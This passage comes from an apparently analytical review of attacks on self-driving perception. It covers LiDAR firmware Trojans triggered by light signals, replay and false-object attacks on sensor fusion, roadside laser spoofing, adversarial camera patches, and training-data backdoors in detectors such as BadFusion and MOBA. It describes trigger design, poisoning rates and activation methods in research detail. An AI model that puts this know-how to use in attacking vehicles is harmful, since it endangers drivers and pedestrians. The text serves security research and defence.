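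However, some of the monitor's apparent advantage over plain fusion may come from a weak baseline. Hallyburton and colleagues mention in a figure caption that plain fusion produced many false tracks even without an attack because they had not tuned it.

The monitor cannot detect frustum translation while the camera's box still matches the false car's box. Even so, it cut the share of unsafe KITTI scenes from 0.60 to 0.35, possibly because the false car often came so close that the two boxes stopped matching.

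Track-to-track fusion stopped nearly all the false alarms except under replay on KITTI. Reverse replay made five of the 36 scenes unsafe, although the fusion design produced no more false tracks than it did without an attack. The danger in those scenes probably came from tracks that gave real cars slightly wrong positions or speeds. Replayed sweeps are only a few seconds old, so a car's replayed position may be close enough to its true one to match the camera's rough distance estimate.

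Hallyburton and colleagues claim in their introduction that the monitor reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to under 20%, and that track-to-track fusion reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% for every attack. But in their results, the monitor let through 25% of false-object attacks on KITTI and 22% on nuScenes. With track-to-track fusion, the two replay attacks still succeeded in 8% and 14% of KITTI scenes. The 5% claim holds if the two datasets are pooled, because reverse replay then succeeds in about 8 of 171 scenes, or 4.7%. But most of those scenes are from nuScenes, and elsewhere in the paper they report 10% for reverse replay. The 14% rate is also uncertain, because with only 36 KITTI scenes it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 29%.

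Another oddity in the KITTI figures for frustum translation is that the share of unsafe scenes, 0.65, cannot come from 36 scenes, because 23 unsafe scenes would give 0.64 and 24 would give 0.67. All the KITTI figures for frustum translation and object removal fit a total of 20 scenes. Most likely, the attacker's code found no suitable target in the other 16, and Hallyburton and colleagues left those scenes out.

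The reported success rates against plain fusion are 60% for frustum translation and 40% for the false object. If frustum translation made 12 of 20 KITTI scenes unsafe and never started in the remaining 16, it succeeded in a third of all 36 KITTI scenes, while the false object succeeded in more than half. Frustum translation might then be the stronger attack when a suitable car is present, but the false object would be more dependable because it doesn't need one.

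### Objects that disappeared

The safety score counts only false alarms, so missed tracks are a better measure of attacks that hide real cars. This table shows how many missed tracks per frame each attack added on KITTI.

| Attack | LiDAR only | Plain fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Forward replay | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 0.86 |
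| Reverse replay | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Object removal | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Frustum translation | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Plain fusion lost very few cars to the object-removal attack, apparently because the camera kept a track alive after the LiDAR points had gone. Adding the monitor made the attack seven times as effective, and track-to-track fusion did no better than the monitor. Both defences drop an object when only one sensor supports it, so they performed almost as badly as the design without a camera. Yet track-to-track fusion got a perfect safety score against this attack on KITTI, with no unsafe scenes.

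The effect on nuScenes was smaller but in the same direction, with missed tracks rising from 0.15 per frame under plain fusion to 0.28 under either defence. Hallyburton and colleagues give these figures less weight because all four designs missed many objects on that dataset.

Under frustum translation, the camera data supports the false car instead of the real one. Plain fusion lost 0.28 real cars per frame, compared with 0.06 under object removal. Track-to-track fusion rejected the false car almost every time but still lost the real one. For a driver, that could mean a collision instead of an unnecessary emergency stop.

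Replay attacks hide the most objects because they replace the whole scene with an old one. Track-to-track fusion seems to handle them better than the other designs, with about 0.8 additional missed tracks per frame compared with 1.5. However, it already missed more objects without an attack, so it had fewer tracks to lose.

Hallyburton and colleagues suggest that statistical tests might detect a replay. For example, real measurement noise does not repeat exactly, so a receiver could compare new sweeps with stored ones. An attacker might respond by adding a little fresh noise to each range measurement. The team tested neither idea, and a successful test would catch only replays, not object removal or frustum translation.

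### Apollo in the CARLA simulator

A recording cannot show whether a car would brake or crash, so Hallyburton and colleagues also connected version 7.0 of Apollo to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Apollo received the altered data while it was driving, so its reactions could change what happened next. They tested the false object and reverse replay.

With a clear lane ahead, the false object caused the emergency braking described earlier. Reverse replay caused Apollo to drive into a stationary car in its lane, whereas without an attack it stopped behind the car. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the crash to errors in object detection. These errors may arise because the distance to a stopped car shrinks as Apollo approaches, so sweeps played backwards show the car moving away.

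The crash occurred while Apollo was fusing camera and LiDAR data, and Hallyburton and colleagues conclude that Apollo relied mainly on the LiDAR for an object's position. They demonstrated two scenarios but did not report repeated trials or a success rate, so the crash shows that reverse replay can defeat this version of Apollo but not how often.

The runs did not use a Trojan either. A separate program intercepted the point clouds on the network between the simulated sensor and Apollo, changed them and passed them on. The effect on Apollo is the same as if the sensor had sent false data, but there are two important differences for the attacker. The program could use the resources of an ordinary computer, whereas malicious firmware would have to share a small processor with the sensor's normal work. Signatures on the sensor's data would also expose changes made on the network, but not changes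 made by a Trojan inside the sensor.

The tests on recorded drives are simplified in a similar way. KITTI and nuScenes store each point cloud as a complete table of points, whereas code inside a sensor would have to alter datagrams one by one as the sensor sent them. Hallyburton and colleagues designed their attacks to respect the datagram format, but neither the tests on recorded drives nor those in simulation measured whether real sensor hardware could carry out the attacks in time.

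### Attacks on the camera alone

All these attacks target the LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test camera attacks in the same way because they found that errors in camera data had little effect. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 pixels to the positions of the camera's boxes, EagerMOT tracked objects almost as well as before. Noise of only half a metre in the LiDAR's boxes made tracking much worse. With LiDAR alone, the tracker stayed within 8.5% of its performance with both sensors. They also note that two other fusion trackers rely mostly on LiDAR to locate objects.

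The noise was large for a KITTI image, where a car 30 metres away is only about 40 pixels wide and an error of 100 pixels would often move its box completely off the car. The result shows that this tracker can manage with a very poor camera, but the noise was random, and an attacker would look for the software's weak points.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested six fusion models on 375 frames from nuScenes, changing only the camera images and not the LiDAR data. Their attack uses adversarial patches, a printed form of adversarial example. To make a patch, they fed images containing it to the model, calculated how each of its pixels affected the confidence scores of the detected objects, and adjusted the pixels to push the scores toward zero. They repeated this until the pattern worked across many frames and under changes in brightness and contrast.

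The first tests used patches on the road, which were meant to hide any object nearby. They measured the effect by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The often-quoted drop from 0.824 to 0.353 was for BEVFusion-PKU, the worst affected of the six models. Its precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. A related model, BEVFusion-MIT, dropped from 0.886 to 0.553. The patches had almost no effect on the other four models, whose scores changed by at most 1.4%.

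Patches attached to the target object itself worked on all six models. The target's average confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects stayed the same. The LiDAR still measured the target cars and pedestrians correctly, with no points missing, so the altered images alone caused the drop.

To test the patches physically, Cheng and colleagues photographed people crossing a closed road and replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these pictures. They matched the people's positions to the original LiDAR data. With a patch in the scene, the average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This is good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, though no car drove toward it and no LiDAR scanned the people in the photographs.

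The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the attackers have very different knowledge. Cheng and colleagues could calculate how every pixel affected the model's output, which requires access to the model or at least a close copy. The attacker in *What Would Trojans Do?* has no access to any model. A Trojan in a camera could insert a patch into the image without anyone having to print it, but the attacker would still need to optimise the pattern for the right model in advance.

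The fusion systems also work differently. In plain fusion, the LiDAR has its own detector, and the camera image cannot change the boxes that detector produces. At most, a bad image can leave a LiDAR box without a match. Five of the models in *Fusion is Not Enough* combine features, the intermediate patterns that a neural network extracts from its inputs, and PointAugmenting adds image features to the LiDAR data even earlier. One network then makes a single decision from the combined data, so misleading camera features can outweigh clear LiDAR evidence. Cheng and colleagues report that most current fusion models merge features because it improves accuracy. They describe Apollo as running perception separately for each sensor and then merging the outputs.

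They also measured detection frame by frame, without a tracker or planner. A tracker might keep following a car whose detection score drops for a few frames, but it would probably lose one that a patch hides for several seconds. The results show that a well-informed attacker can seriously impair detection through the camera, but not how often a vehicle would crash.

The finding that camera attacks matter little therefore applies when the attacker doesn't know the models and the fusion system has an independent LiDAR detector. Even then, it may not extend to the defences that Hallyburton and colleagues propose, because their noise test used EagerMOT without the monitor. Using the camera to check the LiDAR also makes the camera a more valuable target. In track-to-track fusion, the software drops any object that only the LiDAR tracks, so a Trojan that removed a car from the camera image could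 make the software ignore a car that the LiDAR still detected correctly. The attacker would not need access to the carmaker's models, although the Trojan would have to find the car in the image.

### Fusion attacks in the wider literature

Studies of attacks on fusion are still rare. In an April 2026 survey of 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, Khan and colleagues found only seven. Two of these concern systems that work out the car's own position, and the other five, including the frustum study and *Fusion is Not Enough*, concern object detection. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who attack a single sensor often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would have stopped their attack.

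To address part of this gap, Khan and colleagues attacked both sensors at once. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into KITTI camera images and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points in the same place. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car in the scene. They take this as evidence that consistent false data can defeat fusion.

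The experiment offers weak support for that conclusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but both studies led by Hallyburton use it as a LiDAR-only detector. PointPillars usually takes no camera input, so the added points alone would have produced the pedestrian. The general argument is still sensible, since software can't find a mismatch between two sensors if both supply the same false data. Testing it would require a detector that uses both camera and LiDAR data.

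None of the attacks in the survey degrades perception slowly. All aim for an immediate effect, such as a false obstacle or a missing sign. Khan and colleagues identify this as a gap and suggest studying malware that gradually corrupts a LiDAR's calibration. The five attacks in *What Would Trojans Do?* also last only seconds. A slow drift could be harder for track-to-track fusion to catch, because fusion has to tolerate small disagreements about distance.

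Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Hallyburton and colleagues also cite cost as their reason for using recordings and simulators. The 32- and 64-beam LiDARs they considered representative sold for more than $30,000 and $75,000, respectively.

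## A planted LiDAR Trojan tested on real vehicles

In June 2026, Hallyburton and Pajic reported that a real LiDAR could alter its own data quickly enough to fool a vehicle. The earlier tests, on recorded drives and in simulation, had not shown this. They put dormant malware into the firmware of an Ouster OS1-128, a commercial LiDAR with 128 laser channels, and activated it from a distance with a brief light signal. They tested the sensor in a fixed position, on the roof of a moving car, and on an unmanned military vehicle that drove itself.

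The light carries a key, which the malware inside the sensor checks against a stored list. If the key matches, the malware begins altering the point cloud before the sensor sends it to the vehicle's computer. Each key selects a different effect, such as hiding an obstacle or adding a person. Delivering a key takes about 0.4 seconds, and the attacker can then leave. The sensor sends nothing back, so the attacker can tell whether the attack worked only by watching the vehicle.

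Dash, Perkins and Gerdes (2016) had already proposed temperature as a physical trigger in *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel*. Light is a convenient trigger for a LiDAR because the sensor has to accept light from its surroundings to work.

### Distance, reflections and speed

The first trials used two effects, one that removed points and one that added a person-like figure. Hallyburton and Pajic counted a trial as successful if the malware activated and changed the data as intended.

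Indoors, the signal worked at about 150 feet (46 metres) on the same floor. It also worked when the operator pointed the device at a wall or the ceiling, so the attacker did not need precise aim. With the LiDAR on the fourth floor of a stairwell, the signal worked from each of the three floors below. Outdoors, it worked at 200 and 300 feet (61 and 91 metres). The paper's introduction gives a range of more than 100 metres, but the paper lists no trial beyond 300 feet. An attempt through the window of a commercial building failed.

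For the moving tests, the researchers mounted the LiDAR on a car's roof rails and drove past a roadside attacker on campus and suburban roads. The malware activated in passes at up to about 35 mph (56 km/h). At that speed, the car travels roughly 6 metres while the attacker delivers the key. For the driver's safety, the researchers did not connect the LiDAR to the car's controls, so these passes tested the trigger and the altered data but not how a self-driving car would react.

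### Whether the false person looks like a person

A cluster of false points matters only if the vehicle's software treats it as an object. To test whether it would, Hallyburton and Pajic used FCAF3D, a neural network that detects objects in point clouds of indoor scenes. They fine-tuned it on 44 indoor recordings of real people so that it could detect people in data from their LiDAR. On unaltered validation data, the detector's average precision was 0.99 when a predicted box had to overlap the correct one by at least 25%, and 0.90 when it had to overlap by at least 50%.

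They then ran the detector on altered point clouds, including a sequence from a very different setting than the training recordings. The detector kept identifying the injected figure as a person as the attack continued. They had no labelled set of attack recordings, so they give no accuracy figures for the altered data. The result shows that a detector can mistake the figure for a person, but not how often it would.

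A tracker that used only LiDAR could still confirm the false person even if the detector sometimes missed it. Suppose the detector found it in three frames out of four. In the earlier tracking example, each detection added 3.0 points to the score and each miss subtracted 2.3, so the score would rise by about 1.7 points per frame on average, and the tracker would confirm the false person in about three frames. If a camera also covered the same spot and detected nothing, the score would instead fall by about 0.6 points per frame on average. The tracker might still confirm the false person after a chance run of detections, but it would tend to drop it soon afterwards.

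The choice of detector also limits the result. The test used an indoor detector that could only label a cluster a person or ignore it, whereas a self-driving car's detector must also recognize cars, cyclists and other objects. Driving software might respond differently to the same points.

### Three runs on an unmanned vehicle

The most direct evidence comes from tests on an S-MET, an unmanned ground vehicle built to carry soldiers' equipment. It had an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR and cameras, and Hallyburton and Pajic did not modify its autonomy software. The attacker stood about 30 metres away, and an operator supervised every run.

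In one run, the malware put the LiDAR into an error state, and the sensor stopped sending point clouds. The vehicle's health report showed that its tracking system had stopped reporting data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop on a clear path, a sensible response to a failed sensor. The attack would look like an ordinary fault to anyone reading the health report, and only a close examination of the sensor could reveal the cause.

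An attacker may be able to achieve this effect without a Trojan. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes how external electromagnetic interference can remove points or switch a LiDAR off.

In another run, the malware placed false people on the path just ahead of the vehicle and left the rest of the scene unchanged. It also added the gaps that real people would create in the point cloud behind them. The vehicle tried to steer around the false people, but the malware kept inserting them, so the vehicle never found a clear path and eventually aborted its mission.

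The collision happened in the run with a real barrel on the path. The malware deleted the points in front of the vehicle, including those from the barrel. The LiDAR continued to send correctly formatted data on time, so the software had no sensor failure to react to. It treated the space ahead as empty, and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

The malware blanked out a large part of the point cloud. This was cruder than the object-removal attack on recorded drives, which replaced a hidden car with an estimate of the background. The vehicle's existing safeguards did not stop the malware. A check on how many points arrive from each direction might have detected the gap, although open ground can also return few points.

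### Why the cameras did not help

The malware affected only the LiDAR, and the cameras kept working. In the shutdown run, the camera image showed a clear path while the vehicle stood still. Hallyburton and Pajic explain that the LiDAR was this vehicle's main source of geometric information for handling obstacles, so false LiDAR data directly affected how it drove.

The two runs with altered points fit this description, because a rule that follows the LiDAR explains both failures. If the software had required both sensors to detect an obstacle, it should have ignored the false people, which no camera could see. It should also have stopped for the barrel, which the camera could detect, if a detection by either sensor had been enough.

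However, this reading of the barrel run holds only if the camera software could recognise a barrel. It may have been trained only on people and vehicles, or the vehicle may have used its cameras mainly to work out its own position. In either case, the camera software would not have detected the barrel, and the collision would not be evidence of how the vehicle resolves conflicts between sensors. A record of the camera's detections during the run, or the fusion code, would show which explanation is right.

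Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. In their analysis, hiding an object from the LiDAR leads to a collision if the LiDAR dominates fusion and the attack continues with few gaps while the vehicle is close to the object. Keeping the attack going this consistently is hard for a spoofer, but malware in the sensor does it without further effort. In Apollo's simulated crash, the software also relied on the LiDAR for an object's position.

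The S-MET results may not apply to robotaxis, because a carmaker may give cameras and radar more weight. The fusion designs tested on recorded drives also differed greatly in how they handled the same false data. The three runs show that at least one real autonomy system lets a compromised LiDAR override what its working cameras could have contributed, but they don't show how common such systems are.

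### Limits of the tests

Ouster supplied the sensors, and its engineers helped modify the firmware. The study therefore shows what the malware does once installed, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to install it.

The paper reports only a selection of its distance and speed trials. For each arrangement, it reports that the attack worked but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so a reader can't tell whether a drive-by at 35 mph succeeds nine times in ten or once in ten. The distances were measured roughly, and the speeds were read from the car's speedometer. This imprecision would be a minor problem if the paper gave success rates, since an error of a few metres hardly affects the conclusion.

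Each effect on the S-MET was shown once, which is enough to establish that it can happen. Ruling out chance would take repeated runs with and without the malware. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shutdown, because the LiDAR stopped just after the signal. Whether chance could explain the barrel run depends more on details such as how reliably the vehicle stops for the same barrel when the LiDAR works.

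Outsiders cannot examine those details. Hallyburton and Pajic kept the firmware and the S-MET video confidential because both contain proprietary information, though they released the detector code, its data and videos of the distance and speed trials. Withholding the firmware also makes the attack harder to copy, but other researchers are least able to check the study's strongest claim, that the malware caused a real collision.

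In outdoor driving tests, sunlight occasionally matched a key by chance and activated the malware when nobody had sent a signal. This did not happen indoors. One reason for choosing a light trigger was that it would stay inactive during testing before delivery, but manufacturers also test their sensors outdoors, where a Trojan that sometimes caused the system to falsely detect people on an empty road would attract attention. A longer key would make accidental matches rarer, but the attacker would need more time to send it to a moving car. The paper leaves this improvement to future work.

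They also did not test any defences. They argue that existing checks would have trouble detecting the altered data because the data look valid, and they recommend measures such as firmware signing and attestation. This is plausible for the false people, but the large hole in the data from the barrel run might have been easy to detect. Nobody has yet reported results from running an anomaly detector on these recordings.

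### Laser spoofing from the roadside

Hallyburton and Pajic present the implant as a way around the difficulty of spoofing a moving LiDAR from outside. Earlier spoofing experiments had a very short range. *You Can't See Me* (2022), for example, hid a traffic cone from a LiDAR only 2 to 4 metres away.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, follows it with a motorised mount and fires laser pulses at it. Aiming must be precise because a one-degree error misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, though a wide beam helps compensate for small errors. From 110 metres away, the device could follow a car travelling at 60 km/h.

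The device hides an object by flooding the LiDAR with pulses, which makes the genuine points in that direction disappear. Sato and colleagues tested this on a private road with a human driver and a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane, recording four passes at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every frame between 70 and 30 metres and in 96% of frames between 30 and 20 metres. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 40 and 10 metres, so the attack explains the missed detections at close range. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, plus nearly 17 metres for every second before it starts braking.

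Some newer LiDARs use pulse fingerprinting, which marks their own pulses so that they can reject light from other sources. A second version of the attack succeeded against one of these LiDARs in every frame beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h, but in only 50% of frames between 30 and 20 metres. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of frames at that distance without an attack.

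Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car. When they added a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there. It drove at no more than 5 km/h in the collision runs and 15 km/h in the wall runs. As in the Trojan study, the fast passes and the runs with a self-driving vehicle were separate experiments.

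| | Planted LiDAR malware | Roadside laser spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed beforehand | Code in the sensor's firmware | None |
| Longest range tested | 91 metres | 110 metres |
| Highest speed tested | About 56 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Time the light must reach the sensor | About 0.4 seconds | As long as the effect should last |
| Tests on a self-driving vehicle | Emergency stop, aborted mission, collision | Stop at a false wall, collision |

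On current evidence, the implant therefore has no advantage in speed or range. Hallyburton and Pajic cite Sato and colleagues to argue that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles, and they say it requires alignment to less than a micrometre. But the roadside device used a beam about 60 centimetres wide, and its removal attack on ordinary LiDARs did not have to match the timing of the scan.

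### What the implant adds and what it costs

The implant's main practical advantage is that the attacker does not have to keep aiming. To hide a pedestrian from 70 metres down to 20 at 60 km/h, a spoofer must keep its beam on the LiDAR for about three seconds. The implant needs 0.4 seconds and can use reflected light. This advantage is modest for a single pedestrian on a straight road, but much larger if the road bends, something blocks the view, or the attacker wants the effect to continue after the vehicle has driven away. The roadside device works only on flat, straight roads, and the attacker must know the height of the LiDAR.

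Malware inside the sensor can also produce cleaner data than spoofing, because it can give a false person a proper shadow and leave the rest of the scene untouched. Flooding a LiDAR leaves a distinctive random pattern of points, which Sato and colleagues think a simple test could detect. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also addresses detecting such attacks. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents a spoofer from placing false objects precisely, but this would not stop code that edits the data afterwards. Fingerprinting would not stop it either, though a sensor that rejects foreign pulses might also reject the key.

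However, the attacker first has to get the malware into the sensor. Manufacturers usually encrypt LiDAR firmware, so an outsider would probably need help from an employee, a supplier or someone who controls updates. The malware has to work on the particular sensor, survive testing and later updates, and end up in a vehicle that the attacker can find. It also remains in the firmware as evidence, whereas an attacker who spoofs the sensor from outside can take the equipment away afterwards.

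An attacker targeting one car on one road would probably find spoofing easier. The implant makes more sense for someone who wants to affect many vehicles or already has access to the manufacturer. Sato and colleagues put the cost of their spoofing device at about $2,300, plus about $11,400 for a laptop and laboratory equipment, most of which could be replaced with cheaper instruments. Hallyburton and Pajic don't estimate the cost of planting the malware, because Ouster gave them access.

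## Experiments with backdoored perception models

An attacker needs access to a LiDAR's firmware to plant malware in it, but may be able to backdoor a perception model with access to only some of its training data. Developers train these models on large collections of recorded drives, and an attacker can alter a few of those recordings without physical access to a car.

### How a model learns a backdoor

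Suppose an attacker wants a detector to overlook any car that carries a certain sticker. The attacker takes some of the training scenes, adds the sticker to a car in each one, and deletes that car's box from the label, which is the correct answer stored with the scene. Researchers call this data poisoning. The developer then trains the detector on altered and unaltered scenes together. As Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, write it, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

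$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x',y')\in D_{\text{back}}} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y'\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $x$ is an unaltered scene and $y$ is its label. The altered scene $x'$ contains the trigger, and $y'$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $L$ measures how far the detector's output is from the label. The developer does not know that there are two sums, and ordinary training adds up the loss over the whole collection, so the detector learns to respond to the trigger in the same way that it learns to find cars.

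Accuracy on clean data barely changes because the second sum involves only scenes with the trigger. A large network can satisfy both sums if it can distinguish the two kinds of scene, and a test set without the trigger measures only the first sum. Focals Conv-F, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, had an average precision on clean data of 94.8% without poisoning and 95.1% with it.

A backdoor works only if the network can detect the trigger. Chaturvedi and colleagues tried three older camera attacks on MVX-Net, a camera-LiDAR detector, altering 15% of the training data. Precision on clean data fell from 93.8% to between 18.9% and 65.0%. The detector lost most of the trigger when it combined data from the two sensors, so the network received almost the same input with two conflicting labels. It learned to report boxes that were too small whether or not the trigger was present,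 a failure that a developer would notice before releasing the model.

### From a ball on the roof to a sign in the window

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described one of the earliest backdoor attacks in *BadNets* (2017). They added a simple pattern to some training images, and the resulting model gave wrong answers when the pattern appeared. In 2022, Yan Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to LiDAR detectors. A small object returns few LiDAR points, so they used large triggers. Chaturvedi and colleagues mention a cargo bag 1.1 metres long and an exercise ball 0.8 metres across, each mounted on a car's roof.

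Several of the same researchers later looked for a less noticeable trigger. In *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), the trigger looks like an ordinary "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window but has a coating that scatters infrared light in many directions. The attacker can alter some training scenes and labels and knows the LiDAR's wavelength, but has no access to the model or the training process. The researchers added a simulated version of the sign to 15% of the KITTI training data, or about 557 of 3,712 scenes if the rate counts whole scenes. In the altered labels, the car's box was either the wrong size or missing.

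The researchers attached a real sign to a vehicle and recorded about 500 pairs of LiDAR sweeps and camera images at various distances and angles. The sign shrank the bounding box in 94% of cases for VoxelNet and SECOND and in 90% for PointPillars, all of which use only LiDAR. These detectors had learned from a simulated sign and still reacted to a real one, which makes this the strongest physical evidence in the recent LiDAR studies. However, the detectors processed recordings, so the test did not show how a self-driving vehicle would react to the sign.

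The success rates were probably calculated from far fewer than 500 samples. The sign worked in 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% of cases from the left, centre and right, which match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28. These total 46 of 49, or 93.9%, the same as VoxelNet's overall rate. With 49 independent samples, the true rate could be from about 83% to 98%, but recordings of one vehicle are not fully independent.

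Small samples also make it hard to say how much the coating matters. Similar signs printed on paper still worked about half the time. Chaturvedi and colleagues give no rate for the same car without a sign, so some of those boxes might have been too small anyway. On MVX-Net, training with carefully modelled reflections gave a success rate of 95.9%, compared with 91.8% when the simulated points had random brightness. If both tests used 49 samples, the difference is two samples.

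The paper also reports that earlier attacks had much lower average success rates, about 39% for Zhang's method and 45% for BadLiDet, a 2023 attack that makes small changes to the point cloud. (The paper's text swaps the two attacks' figures for VoxelNet.) But both attacks had to use the window sign instead of their own triggers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the ball on the roof would have worked.

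### When clean data from the other sensor helps

The BadFusion attack puts its trigger in the camera image and leaves the LiDAR data unchanged. The attacker can alter training images and labels but knows nothing about the model's structure or parameters. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it on KITTI with three detectors that attach features from the camera image to LiDAR points.

In two of these detectors, MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F, the clean LiDAR data gave some protection against older camera attacks. These detectors use image features only at the spots that correspond to LiDAR points. Usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15-by-15 trigger coincide with a LiDAR point, and those pixels change from scene to scene. Against Focals Conv-F, the older attacks succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time. The third detector, EPNet, blends the image features around each point, so it takes in more of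 the trigger. Two of the three older attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time.

BadFusion avoids this problem by using a pattern that survives sparse sampling and placing it where many LiDAR points fall on the car. The attack shrank the boxes in 95% of cases on MVX-Net, 91% on Focals Conv-F and 92% on EPNet. The paper's text gives 94% for EPNet, but its table lists that figure for a version in which the attacker also has access to the LiDAR data. Adding noise to the images or compressing them hardly reduced the success rate on MVX-Net.

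The stated poisoning rate is again 15%, but it seems to be a percentage of vehicles, not scenes. Chaturvedi and colleagues mention that going from 15% to 20% added 800 altered samples, which implies about 16,000 samples in total, far more than the 3,712 training scenes. At 15%, the attacker would have altered about 2,400 vehicles.

BadFusion includes no physical trial. The trigger always had the same size in pixels, whereas a real sticker looks smaller from farther away. On a car 30 metres ahead, a sticker would have to be more than 60 centimetres wide to span 15 pixels in a KITTI image. The attack still worked 90% of the time with a trigger 10 pixels wide, which would require a sticker over 40 centimetres wide at that distance.

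MOBA tests the opposite case, with the trigger in the LiDAR data and clean camera images during training. On MVX-Net, the real sign shrank bounding boxes in 96% of cases, so the camera gave no visible protection against that attack. The sign made the car disappear in 58% of cases, compared with 95% on the LiDAR-only VoxelNet. The clean images may have helped MVX-Net detect some of the cars, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

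A clean sensor is less useful against a backdoor than against spoofing. A spoofer makes the sensors disagree in a way the model has never encountered. Poisoned training data contain many such disagreements, each labelled in the attacker's favour, so the model learns to ignore an ordinary-looking car in one sensor's data when the other sensor shows the trigger.

There is also no fair test of whether a trigger works better in both sensors than in one. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi and colleagues compared their LiDAR trigger with an adapted version of BadFusion that apparently altered data from both sensors. The adapted version succeeded less often, in 63% of cases, but it also simulated the sign differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of using both sensors.

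Separate camera and LiDAR detectors should offer better protection than a single network that combines both sensors, because a camera detector trained on clean images would still find a car that a backdoored LiDAR detector overlooks. The system would need a fusion rule that keeps an object only one sensor detects, as plain fusion mostly did in the earlier object-removal tests. Neither study tested its backdoors on a system with separate detectors.

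### Poisoning with correct labels

If an attacker deletes a car's box from the label, anyone who compares the label with the scene can see that the box is missing. In a clean-label attack, every label stays correct. The attacker adds the trigger to correctly labeled cars, so the model learns to associate the trigger with cars. When a pedestrian later carries the trigger past the self-driving car, the detector reports a car instead of a pedestrian.

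This is harder to achieve because the network can recognise a car with the trigger from the car alone, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. The attacker has to design a trigger that is at least as informative to the network as the car itself.

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, argue that clean-label attacks are more realistic, because outside labels go through review and companies that label data themselves control the process closely. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, a 2025 study by Chen, Feng and colleagues, instead assumes that the attacker works for an outside labelling service. The study notes that the nuScenes dataset credits the company Scale AI for labels and that another driving dataset used Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Both positions are reasonable, since a reviewer would probably notice many missing cars but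 might miss a few boxes that are slightly too small.

To design their trigger, Parsons and Li trained a separate detector to recognise cars. They started with a ball of random points with a radius of 1 metre and moved the points until that detector confidently detected a car at the ball's location. They then added the points to cars in the KITTI training data and continued training an existing PointPillars model. The attacker needs examples of cars but no knowledge of PointPillars.

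The poisoning rate of 0.5% refers to frames, so the attacker altered 16 of the 3,260 training frames, changing one car in each. If KITTI contains as many training vehicles as the BadFusion figures imply, the attacker changed about one vehicle in a thousand. Training went through the data about 40 times, so the model processed frames with the trigger roughly 640 times.

Parsons and Li tested the backdoor by placing the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. The detector reported a car nearby instead of the person in 63% of the pedestrian cases and 83% of the cyclist cases, an average of 73%. In another 26% of cases, the detector reported neither the person nor a car in their place.

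It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the backdoor. The trigger consisted of 1,000 points, far more than a distant pedestrian normally returns, and Parsons and Li had designed it to look like a car to a detector without a backdoor. The earlier experiments on fusion showed that fewer than 200 added points can mislead unpoisoned detectors, so an unpoisoned PointPillars might also report a car, or miss the pedestrian, when the trigger is present. Parsons and Li did not test this. They compared the trigger with a random ball of points, also with poisoned training, which caused the detector to label people as cars in 42% of cases and disrupted detection in every case.

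Some evidence suggests that the model did learn from the poisoned examples. In a wider series of tests, the share of people reported as cars rose with the poisoning rate, up to 83%. But the total share of disrupted detections changed much less and was high in almost all of them. Hiding a person under a dense cluster of points may not need a backdoor, while getting the model to report that person as a car seems to depend partly on the poisoned examples.

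The claim that the model kept its normal performance is also uncertain. Its average precision fell by 6.1 points, from 63.6% to 57.5%. Parsons and Li attribute the loss to the additional training, because the model trained with random balls lost 7.7 points. But both models were trained on poisoned data. Giving a model the same additional training on clean data would have shown whether the poison contributed.

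The attack transferred only partly to SECOND, even though Parsons and Li altered 10% of the frames and counted a car up to 5 metres away as a success, compared with 3 metres for PointPillars. The designed trigger made SECOND detect people as cars in 47.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the random ball. When they ignored detections with a score below 0.5, the designed trigger succeeded more often than the ball, in 25.5% of cases compared with 8%.

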